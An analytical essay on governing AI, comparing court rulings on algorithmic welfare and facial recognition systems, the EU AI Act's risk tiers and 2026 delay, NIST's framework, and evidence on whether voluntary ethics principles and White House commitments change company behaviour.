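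The judges also considered proportionality, although they didn't need to, and sided with the police. The cameras had led to two arrests on the first occasion and had picked out a man who had made a bomb threat on the second, while the effect on Bridges was slight. His lawyers wanted the court to count everyone else the cameras had scanned. The Court of Appeal replied that a negligible impact doesn't become weightier because other people experience it too, and that balancing calls for judgement rather than multiplication. This reasoning poses a difficulty for anyone who hopes to score rights numerically. However, the judges accepted that a court might need to consider everyone affected when somebody challenges a general policy or a statute.

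Bridges also won under British equality law, because the police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. There was no clear evidence of bias, but the law required the police to check. Their data protection impact assessment was also inadequate, because it assumed that they weren't infringing the right to private life. The court granted a declaration on the points Bridges had won.

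### Newer rulings from Madrid and London

In a weightier judgment in September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who receives help with electricity bills. Civio (2025), a transparency organisation, had first asked for the code in 2018. The government resisted, citing security and intellectual property, but the court ruled that neither was an absolute barrier to disclosure.

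The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025) describes access to public information as a constitutional right that people can exercise against the administration, not only a principle that guides it. This is the difference between the rights and principles frameworks. A Spanish ministry committed to transparency only as a principle could have kept BOSCO's code secret. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that the organisation found errors in 2019 that kept eligible people from receiving aid, and the code should show whether there are others. But the case took seven years, and a household that BOSCO wrongly refused would still have to pursue its own claim.

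A similar dispute over benefits has gone before French judges. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (January 2026) described a coalition's challenge to the risk score used by the national family benefits agency. The agency had just published the code, but the coalition said this was not enough because an internal study from 2025 had recognised the score's discriminatory effects.

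In February 2024, a facial recognition system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker walking near London Bridge, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, unsuccessfully challenged the policy that the Metropolitan Police adopted later that year.

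In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court found that the Metropolitan Police's policy had the limits missing in South Wales. The policy permits facial recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires officers to assess proportionality before every deployment. The claimants didn't challenge the policy's proportionality or rely on the equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling also comes from a lower court than *Bridges*, and Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal was planned.

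| Question | SyRI, 2020 | Bridges, 2020 | Thompson and Carlo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Left open | Failed | Passed |
| Legitimate aim | Passed | Not disputed | Not challenged |
| Suitability | Passed | Not disputed | Not challenged |
| Necessity | Failed, together with balance | Not argued on appeal | Not challenged |
| Balance | Failed | Passed | Not challenged |

Both defeats were over rules and safeguards that a determined government could improve. Under its policy, the Metropolitan Police can now point to clear published limits and go on scanning faces. People who wanted better rules will count that as a success, but those who think police shouldn't scan crowds at all have gained very little from the legal basis requirement. They would have to win on necessity or balance.

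### How rights reach companies

The defendants in all these cases were public bodies, while private companies build much of the technology. Critics of the human rights framework therefore say it restrains the wrong parties. Human rights treaties bind states, and a claimant usually can't sue a software firm for breaching one.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights have three elements, known as "protect, respect and remedy". States must refrain from committing abuses and also protect people from abuses by companies, by passing laws and by investigating and punishing abuses. Chatham House infers that governments can't simply wait to see how AI develops. Much of the protection comes through ordinary statutes. For example, a bank's customer can't invoke the European Convention directly against the bank, but she can invoke data protection and discrimination law, which give effect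 to some of the same rights.

Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even if local law requires less. They should carry out due diligence, which means looking for ways their products could harm people's rights, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. Corporate AI reviews often omit parts of this. According to Chatham House, many cover only a few issues, such as bias and privacy, and end once the product is finished, and the companies publish little about the risks they found. Some companies also weigh risks to people against the product's expected benefits, whereas human rights due diligence requires them to reduce the risks.

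Remedy is partly the state's job, through courts and regulators, and partly the company's. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should help put it right and give people a way to complain before they need a lawyer.

The firm that supplied the invented city's system should have compared its error rates for minority and other claimants before selling it, and again once it was running. The city can require this in the contract, as Amsterdam does by making algorithm suppliers meet standards on explainability and bias. In Bridges, South Wales Police had licensed their software from a supplier but still had a duty to ask about bias, which gives public buyers a strong reason to include such requirements.

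These arrangements only partly address the criticism. Because the Guiding Principles are soft law, a company that skips its due diligence may face nothing worse than bad publicity. The EU adopted a directive in 2024 to make due diligence compulsory for large companies, but has since postponed and narrowed it. A person may have as good a claim against a company as against a city where a statute applies, but otherwise the corporate responsibility to respect rights is about as enforceable as an ethics code.

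### Can an engineer use a right?

Chatham House argues that courts have spent decades working out what human rights require and how to weigh them against other interests, and that the resulting obligations are relatively clear. It says AI ethics has no comparable body of work. Programmers need this interpretation because "respect private life" is, on its own, no more useful to them than "be fair".

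The cases support some of this. An engineer can extract design requirements from the SyRI judgment: use less data, document the indicators, keep evidence that they work, and tell people when the system has reported them. In Bridges, the judges called the automatic and almost instant deletion of unmatched faces crucial, and wanted the rules to require it, not just describe it. The Netherlands Court of Audit has turned similar concerns into an audit framework. It examined nine government algorithms and found that six fell short on matters such as privacy, bias and governance.

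Lawmakers can also narrow the gap by working field by field. In health care, for example, they can start from the treaties and data protection rules that already bind hospitals, identify what AI changes, and write any rules that are missing. A patient's existing right to information might become a right to know that an AI system contributed to a diagnosis and to learn its reasoning on request. The Council of Europe has gone further and drafted a treaty on AI.

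But courts seldom set numerical limits. South Wales Police's limit of one false alert per 1,000 came from the force's own operating procedure. No judgment described here settles whether the invented city's engineers may flag minority claimants at 1.25 times the rate for others, or at twice the rate. The law is also not always as clear in advance as its supporters suggest. In Bridges, two panels of senior judges looked at the same police documents. One found a "clear and sufficient legal framework" and the other found too much discretion, so an engineer working in 2018 could not have known which view would prevail.

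Rights therefore must be specified, just as principles must, but a court has the authority to settle disputes over what a right requires, and its decision guides the next case. However, the ruling may arrive years after the engineers have made their choice.

### Who agreed that rights are universal?

When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, no state voted against it, but eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. Much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Critics have argued ever since that the Declaration presents Western ideas about the individual as universal. In the Bangkok Declaration of 1993, Asian governments accepted that human rights are universal but insisted that regional differences and different historical, cultural and religious backgrounds were significant.

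Human rights have a better claim to worldwide agreement than AI ethics does. Dozens of former colonies had joined the UN by 1966, when the General Assembly adopted the two covenants with no votes against. The collections of AI guidelines contain almost nothing from Africa and little from Latin America. Raz's account also supports this claim, because people have an interest in not losing their income through an official's mistake whether or not they were raised in the West.

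The two countries that build the most powerful AI models have not ratified all the main human rights treaties. The United States has never ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. Chatham House acknowledges that states increasingly contest the universality of human rights, though it still sees broad global agreement that the old commitments matter. It concludes that governments should apply the existing framework to AI, because current tensions between them make a new one unlikely.

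Some critics also object to the focus on individuals when an algorithm sorts people into groups. They propose a right to group privacy, which would belong to the people a system groups together. Chatham House thinks this idea has political uses but can't replace individual rights, and worries that a group's rights could displace those of its members. Honest minority claimants in the invented city have a discrimination claim even without a group right, since the law already lets each of them complain about how the city treats the group.

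Universal rights leave room for national differences. The Dutch judges in the SyRI case allowed their government a "margin of appreciation", the latitude that European human rights law gives states to decide what their societies need. Two countries could respect the same right even if one banned live facial recognition and the other permitted it under strict rules. This latitude makes universal rights easier to accept, but it also makes the common standard less definite.

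Enforcement of human rights varies far more between countries than the texts do. The claimants against SyRI, South Wales Police and BOSCO all had judges willing to rule against the authorities, and the authorities could be expected to comply. Someone receiving benefits in another country may have the same right to private life under the same UN covenant but no court that will hear her case.

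## The case for risk-based regulation

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for systems with a higher assessed risk. Its supporters want somebody to check a system before anyone depends on it, and want most of the checking to happen where a mistake would do the most damage. People who rely on their rights usually have to wait until a system has harmed them and then go to court. Civio, for example, waited seven years for BOSCO's source code.

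Suppose the invented city runs its fraud score and 19 minor AI systems, such as a spam filter and a program that plans routes for bin lorries, and has 100 days a year for auditing them. If its auditors spend five days on each system, they will waste most of their time on the minor ones and may never find out why the fraud score flags so many minority claimants. If they spend one day on each minor system, they have 81 days left for the fraud score.

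The same reasoning applies to companies' costs. If a law required the same tests and paperwork for every system, the maker of the spam filter would pay about as much as the maker of the fraud score, with almost no benefit to the public. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, most AI systems pose limited or no risk. If that is right, legislators can leave most of the industry alone and still address most of the danger.

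Other fields already use risk-based regulation. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* describes European meat inspection, in which farmers and abattoirs share information about food risks, and inspectors re-examine any animal or carcass that shows signs of a problem. Inspectors can measure the risk by testing for bacteria such as salmonella. No laboratory test detects discrimination, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well regulators can measure the risks of AI.

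### Prevention before injury

Lawsuits are a poor way to control AI. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) collects the reasons from a decade of legal scholarship. A person suing over an AI system has to show what caused the harm, even though the software may be opaque and its programmers may not have foreseen what it would do. Expert witnesses are expensive. Many AI harms are also small for each victim but large in total. In the invented city, few honest claimants would hire a lawyer over one upsetting investigation, but the city investigates 3,500 people.

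Data protection and discrimination law mostly leave it to affected people to notice a violation and seek redress, but victims may not know that they have a case. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) calls the difficulty of recognising and mitigating harm afterwards one of the main justifications for prevention. In the invented city, a flagged claimant who receives a letter from an investigator doesn't see the gap between the error rates for minority and other claimants, but a tester could discover it before launch.

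Kaminski illustrates the difference between the two approaches with a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. In court, the backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Federal safety investigators examined Uber's earlier decisions and found that the company had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one and had overridden the Volvo's own automatic brakes to avoid false alarms. In Volvo's tests, those brakes would have prevented the crash 17 times out of 20.

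A regulator inspecting Uber's tests in 2017 could have insisted on a second crew member and working automatic emergency braking. The danger was detectable, but Arizona had chosen permissive regulation, so nobody knows whether a regulator would have spotted it.

Rules that apply before launch also affect how a system is designed, so they protect everyone it affects. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that this argument is common among scholars who favour prevention over later litigation. If the invented city's supplier had been required to compare error rates before selling its product, it might have removed the postcodes for every customer, whereas a claimant who wins in court may get only her own decision reversed.

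### Regulating risk and scaling rules to risk

A government can regulate something because it is risky without making the rules proportionate to the risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) distinguishes "risk regulation", in which risk is the reason for intervening, from a "risk-based approach", which uses risk assessments to decide how strict the rules should be.

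The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to American food law in 1958, regulated a risk without scaling the restriction to the size of that risk. It prohibited any food additive that research had linked to cancer, however small the danger. By contrast, a tax office that audits the returns most likely to contain mistakes scales its work to risk, although tax law exists to raise money and not to keep people safe.

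The AI Act regulates AI in advance and scales its requirements to risk, and people can accept either idea without the other. Someone might think AI dangerous enough to need a law but prefer a licence for every system, as regulators require for every new medicine. Someone else might see little special danger in AI and still want inspectors to start with the riskiest uses. The argument about attention and cost supports only the scaling, while the argument about prevention supports regulating in advance and would support a licensing system equally well.

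### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act mostly classifies uses of AI by risk, so the same software can fall into different tiers depending on its purpose. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

| Part of the Act | Examples | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, scraping faces from the internet | No sale or use, with some exceptions | February 2025; the newest ban, December 2026 |
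| High-risk, listed uses | Marking exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight, an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, product route | AI that controls a surgical robot | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or its output | August 2026, with four extra months for some providers |
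| Everything else | Spam filters, most video games | No duties specific to the tier; voluntary codes | – |

The Act bans nine practices that legislators considered a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods and rights. Some of the bans have exceptions. Employers, for example, may use AI to infer workers' emotions only for medical or safety reasons. A court challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition failed in London, but the Act would ban its use in the EU unless officers were searching for missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or another threat to life, or identifying suspects in serious crimes.

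A system can become high-risk by two routes. The product route covers AI that is a product under certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. A 2026 amendment narrowed this route by excluding AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. Software that guides a surgical robot's arm still counts, but software that schedules the robot's cleaning probably doesn't.

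The listed-use route depends on Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use that poses at least as much risk as those already listed. Providers can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk.

The Commission presents the transparency duties as a separate tier, called "limited risk", but Gasiola and colleagues agree with legal scholars who don't regard this as a distinct level. The scholars seem to be right, since a chatbot that decides on benefit claims would be high-risk and would also have to identify itself as a machine.

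Kaminski, writing about the draft Act, warned that its tiers were probably too sharp and could cause "cliff effects". A company just inside Annex III takes on the full set of duties, while a competitor just outside takes on none. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, the Act adjusts the duties within the high-risk tier to each system's purpose and actual risk, which softens the effect a little. This adjustment doesn't help the company at the edge, which has a strong incentive to describe its product as something else.

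### Which tier for the invented fraud score?

Suppose the invented city is in the EU. Its lawyers should first check that the ban on social scoring does not apply. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an uncomfortably close example: a welfare agency estimates the probability of benefit fraud from unrelated data such as ethnic origin or skin colour. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines do not treat fraud detection as social scoring if it has a clearly defined purpose and complies with the law. Any unfavourable treatment must also be justified and proportionate.

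The city has a defined purpose, and most of its data presumably concern the claims. The postcodes are harder to justify because they may be a proxy for ethnic origin. The supplier would be safer removing them, or having good evidence that they predict fraud for some other reason. It should also check whether the ban on predicting crimes solely from a person's profile applies, since benefit fraud is a crime in many countries. A score based on facts such as undeclared wages would be much easier to defend.

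If the system avoids the bans, it almost certainly belongs in the high-risk tier, because Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city might argue that its system only chooses whom to investigate. That argument would fail if payments stopped as soon as the system flagged someone. It would be stronger if payments continued until an investigator found evidence, but a flag could still lead the city to reclaim the money.

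The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support the stricter reading. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples consistently treat AI as high-risk if it materially influences decisions about people's access to services such as benefits. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, reports that human involvement doesn't change a system's classification, so the city can't avoid the high-risk tier by citing the role of its investigators.

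ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* mentions Annex III's exception for detecting financial fraud. The exception is part of the entry on credit scoring and doesn't extend to public benefits.

### Identify, estimate, mitigate, accept

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use. The provider identifies the risks, estimates them, reduces them and decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable. It repeats these steps as new information arrives.

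The invented city's supplier would start by listing the ways its system could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The list should include wrongful investigations, lost income, the higher error rate for minority claimants, and foreseeable misuse. For example, some caseworkers will probably treat a flag as proof, because people who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it.

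*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft Act, argues that Article 9 should also cover risks that remain even if a provider meets all the Act's other requirements. A provider could have excellent data, complete documentation and a human reviewer, and its system might still frighten honest people out of claiming.

To estimate the risks, the supplier tests the system against measures and thresholds it set beforehand. It can calculate the probability of a wrongful flag from the city's figures. The severity depends on what the city does after a flag, since a phone call is much less harmful than a missed rent payment. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, so the supplier must choose its own way of combining probability and severity.

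The Act puts changes to a system's design ahead of instructions and training. Removing the postcodes is a design change that would cut the number of honest people flagged from 3,500 to 2,688. The supplier could then instruct the city to keep paying claimants during investigations and train caseworkers to treat a flag only as a reason to look into a claim.

Finally, the supplier must decide whether 2,688 wrongful flags are acceptable, because it can't lawfully sell the system if they aren't. Risk regulators are more candid than most about this kind of decision. Australia's financial regulator, for example, says that some failures are inevitable and that it only makes them less likely. But the AI Act gives the supplier no number to aim for, and the supplier loses a sale if it decides that the risk is too high.

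The cycle then starts again with evidence from real use. If a large local factory closed, hundreds of honest people might suddenly file unusual claims, and a system trained on earlier years might flag them. A supplier that stopped monitoring the system after launch would miss this.

### A delay of 16 months

These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The stated reasons include delays in guidance, in the technical standards that set out how companies can comply, and in setting up national authorities to supervise the rules.

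Accounts of the amendment, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, give different adoption dates because it went through several stages. The Official Journal records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, the date it bears. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives that day as the date of adoption. The Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

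The invented city may have even longer. The legal newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. Until then, a system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the new duties unless its provider significantly changes the design. Removing the postcodes in 2028 might trigger all of the duties two years early, so a rule meant to spare companies from reworking old products could discourage the supplier from fixing this one.

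Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment leaves these problems in place. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. By contrast, ERTICO, a transport partnership with an interest in lighter rules for its sector, welcomes "a more proportionate and innovation-friendly framework" in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

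Raposo is right about the core duties. The amendment didn't change Article 9, and the invented city's supplier will eventually have to do nearly everything that the original Act required. ERTICO has a better case on two other changes, which are more than cosmetic for the companies concerned. Mid-sized companies can now submit the simplified technical documentation that the original Act allowed only for smaller ones, and makers of AI-enabled machinery will follow the machinery law instead of most of the AI Act.

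The legislators say they wanted to make compliance easier without reducing protection. They kept the wording of most protections, but anyone a listed system harms in 2027 will have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. The amendment also benefits some people sooner, because it lets organisations that use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The invented city could use this power to measure the gap between its minority claimants and the others, provided it restricted access to the data and deleted them afterwards.

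The AI standards may be late because they require political choices as well as technical work, in which case more time alone won't finish them. Kaminski objected to the draft Act because it left contested policy questions, such as what counts as fair, to private standards bodies. Kaminski also cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who found that American regulators of toxic chemicals often missed deadlines while experts searched for a technical answer to a political question.

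The delay also means that nobody can yet say whether the high-risk duties prevent harm. The case for them still rests on experience with products such as food and medicines.

### NIST's framework and South Korea's statute

American companies can follow a similar cycle without any law requiring it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions:

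- **Govern:** give people responsibility for AI risks and build a culture in which staff can raise them.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect.
- **Measure:** test the system and keep track of the risks.
- **Manage:** decide which risks matter most, and act on them.

A company can adopt all, some or none of this. NIST also says that setting limits on acceptable risk isn't its job. If the invented city's supplier were American, it could follow the framework carefully and decide that a ratio of 2.7 between the two groups was tolerable without breaking any NIST rule.

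NIST calls the framework a "living document" and added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The recommendation shows how easily a government can reopen a voluntary text, including its guidance on which harms to look for.

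Kaminski traces the AI Act to the scoring schemes of British regulators, and NIST's framework to enterprise risk management, the methods companies use to protect themselves from losses. These origins affect what counts as a risk. To the supplier, 3,500 wrongful flags may be a minor risk because few of the people flagged will ever sue. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* recommended stating clearly that Article 9 covers risks to individuals, groups and society, not just to the provider.

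South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the European model but much lighter. Its category of "high-impact" AI covers fields such as health care, hiring, loans and public services. Companies must manage the risks of these systems, keep them under human supervision and explain their results as far as is technically feasible. The Act has no list of prohibited practices. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing any fines. A company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules could pay up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

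The South Korean supplier of a fraud score would therefore have legal duties that its American competitor lacks, but paying the fine might be cheaper than rebuilding its product.

### Does regulating a system mean accepting it?

Kaminski supports some risk regulation of AI but thinks it comes with "policy baggage". Regulators who define a problem as a risk usually assume that people will use the technology. They try to make it safer, and seldom ask whether people should use it at all. Kaminski calls this attitude "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin.

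In the invented city, for example, Article 9 requires the supplier to make its fraud score less harmful. It doesn't require anyone to ask whether the city could catch as many frauds by hiring more caseworkers, and the supplier has no reason to raise the question. A judge applying the proportionality test would have to consider less intrusive alternatives, but only after somebody had sued.

*Regulating AI* (2026) found the same assumption in US state policy reports. The reports treated AI as unavoidable and largely ignored the possibility of slowing or refusing its adoption. Industry also had a disproportionate voice in the committees that wrote them. This evidence comes from American states, so it can't settle what European legislators assumed.

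The AI Act does, however, prohibit some uses of AI outright. Its drafters decided that nobody should use social scoring, and the 2026 amendment added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The maker of a "nudification" app cannot keep offering it by assessing the risk and adding safeguards.

This reply shows that risk regulation doesn't always presume deployment, but Kaminski doesn't claim that it always does. Kaminski counts bans among the tools of risk regulation, acknowledges those in the draft Act, and points out that American regulators keep medicines off the market until satisfied that they are safe. Kaminski criticizes the lighter kind of regulation that legislators usually choose for AI. Outside the nine banned practices, the AI Act is still mostly of this kind. Even the new ban lets a provider sell a general image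 generator that people could misuse in this way, if it has reasonable safeguards.

A legislature could change the presumption for more uses without banning them. It could require a licence for fraud scores, for instance, which a city would get only if it showed that ordinary checks wouldn't work. Kaminski considers conditional licences a neglected tool, partly because a regulator could withdraw one if a user broke its conditions. Licensing would cost more and delay useful systems, so it makes sense only for a short list of uses.

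Kaminski's other main complaint, which the bans do not address, is that risk regulation neglects the people it fails to protect. It typically provides them no compensation. Regulators also lose the information that lawsuits produce, since each successful claim reveals a harm they had missed. Kaminski found it odd that a draft law aimed largely at protecting human rights gave no rights to the people AI systems affect.

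The final Act improved on the draft by letting anyone complain to a regulator about a suspected breach. For most kinds of listed high-risk system, a person can also demand an explanation of a significant decision that relied on the system. Neither right brings compensation. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) recommended separating harms that arise within an AI system from those with outside causes, and dividing liability between developers and the organisations that use their systems. Under that approach, the invented city's supplier might pay for errors that came from the postcodes, and the city might pay for stopping benefits too soon.

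The EU hasn't followed this advice for most of the harms in the invented city. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI. The EU's new product liability rules cover software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data. Defenders of the AI Act can fairly say that it leaves other laws in place and that one statute needn't do everything. But a claimant who missed her rent because of a wrongful flag would have to use those other laws to recover her money, even if the supplier had fully complied with Article 9.

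## Do voluntary principles change what companies do?

The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply, and American federal law has no equivalent, so much still depends on whether companies act on ethics principles that nobody can enforce. The invented city's supplier might promise on its website to treat people fairly, but this would help honest minority claimants only if somebody at the company then compared the error rates and removed the postcodes.

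### What medicine has that AI development lacks

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) explained why principles that work for doctors might not work for software developers. Medicine has shared aims, long-established professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and ways of holding people to account. Mittelstadt argued that AI development was short of all four.

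A doctor and a patient may disagree about treatment, but both want the patient to get better. The doctor also has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Private AI companies and their employees owe that kind of duty mainly to shareholders. The claimants in the invented city aren't even the supplier's customers. If the supplier might lose its contract by removing the postcodes, nobody in the negotiation has a professional duty to take the claimants' side.

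Doctors can also draw on a long record of guidance on good conduct, some of it written after scandals. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and now gives detailed opinions on many practices and technologies. Nazi experiments on human beings led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947. By comparison, the codes of the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical. Developers may also never learn whom their decisions have hurt, and research has linked distance from potential victims to worse professional conduct.

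Medical staff seldom reason directly from principles. They follow hospital policies and precedents, which committees and professional boards have tested and revised. AI developers had few such policies or precedents in 2019, so they had to decide for themselves how to interpret their principles.

Medicine and computing differ most in accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but that person can still write software.

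One objection is that hospitals have budgets too, and that private companies develop many new treatments. Mittelstadt replies that strict regulation stops them from putting profit ahead of patients' health. That seems right, but it suggests that much of the effect on conduct in medicine comes from law and licensing, and that principles mainly guide the people who write and apply the rules. Mittelstadt's proposals support this reading. They include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, and judging whole companies and their business models as well as individual engineers.

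The supply of methods has grown since 2019. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) found 938 tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Training materials were the rarest type. The catalogue's 24 certification schemes mainly covered testing and monitoring, with little on design and data collection. A supplier that relied on such a scheme might discover the trouble with postcodes only after building its model around them. Mittelstadt's complaint, however, was about the lack of proven methods, and a catalogue doesn't show which tools work.

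### The ACM experiment of 2018

When the ACM updated its code of ethics in 2018, for the first time since 1992, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affected developers' decisions. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, they asked 63 students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios, each with an ethical problem. They told some participants to consider the code, compared their answers with those of a control group, and found no effect. In a news release from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill called it admirable to keep the code up to date but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

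This is the best-known experiment on the subject, and Munn (2022) relies on it in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. But the experiment tested a code in its weakest form. The participants considered the code once, answered questions about imaginary situations, and had no manager who would reward or punish them. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of codes in other professions, which found a discernible effect on unethical behaviour when organisations enforced a code and made it part of their culture, but not when a code merely existed.

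The experiment also found that participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics.

### Ethics in place of regulation

Principles could do harm even if they changed nothing inside companies. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 major guidelines and argued that by publishing its own guidelines, the industry in effect tells legislators that self-governance is enough. A company facing calls for binding rules can point to its membership of an ethics association such as the Partnership on AI.

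Munn adds that ethics work uses money and staff that could go to something more effective, such as auditing. One of Munn's examples is an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects but that had no power to veto them. Such a council could improve the company's reputation without any risk to its products, which critics call ethics-washing.

These are arguments about motives and likely effects. Neither Hagendorff nor Munn identifies a bill that legislators dropped because companies had published principles, which is the sort of evidence needed to support the charge. Defenders reply that nobody should expect guidelines to enforce themselves, and that legislators and standards bodies can use their contents. Engineers at the IEEE, for example, used a discussion document on ethical design as the starting point for several technical standards. In the EU, the ethics guidelines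 that an expert group published in 2019 did not prevent legislation, and the AI Act's preamble refers back to them.

Britain still relies on non-statutory principles, which is closer to what the critics fear. But the government itself issued those principles, so they are poor evidence that companies used ethics to prevent legislation.

The American record fits the case for voluntary principles less well. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, which said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Later that year President Biden issued an executive order with some mandatory requirements. President Trump has since rescinded the order, but the voluntary commitments remain.

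### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments were more specific than a principle such as fairness. They included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a thief could copy and run.

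In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

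The average score was 53% (52% in another version of the paper). OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators).

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
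| Testing models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The two figures for model weights come from different parts of the paper. Palantir, a data analytics company, gets no credit in the lower figure but full marks in the detailed scores. By either figure, at least ten companies had published nothing that met any of the three security indicators.

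The 92% at the top of the table is inflated because eight of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and received the points automatically. Without those points, the overall average falls from 53% to 50%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so these scores do not show what share of their promises companies kept. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have guarded its model weights carefully and had good reason not to describe how. The researchers could also be generous, as when they credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

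The study also can't show what the companies would have done if they had signed nothing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies would probably do this anyway because it is good advertising. The first seven signatories scored an average of 69%, and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect differences that existed before anyone signed.

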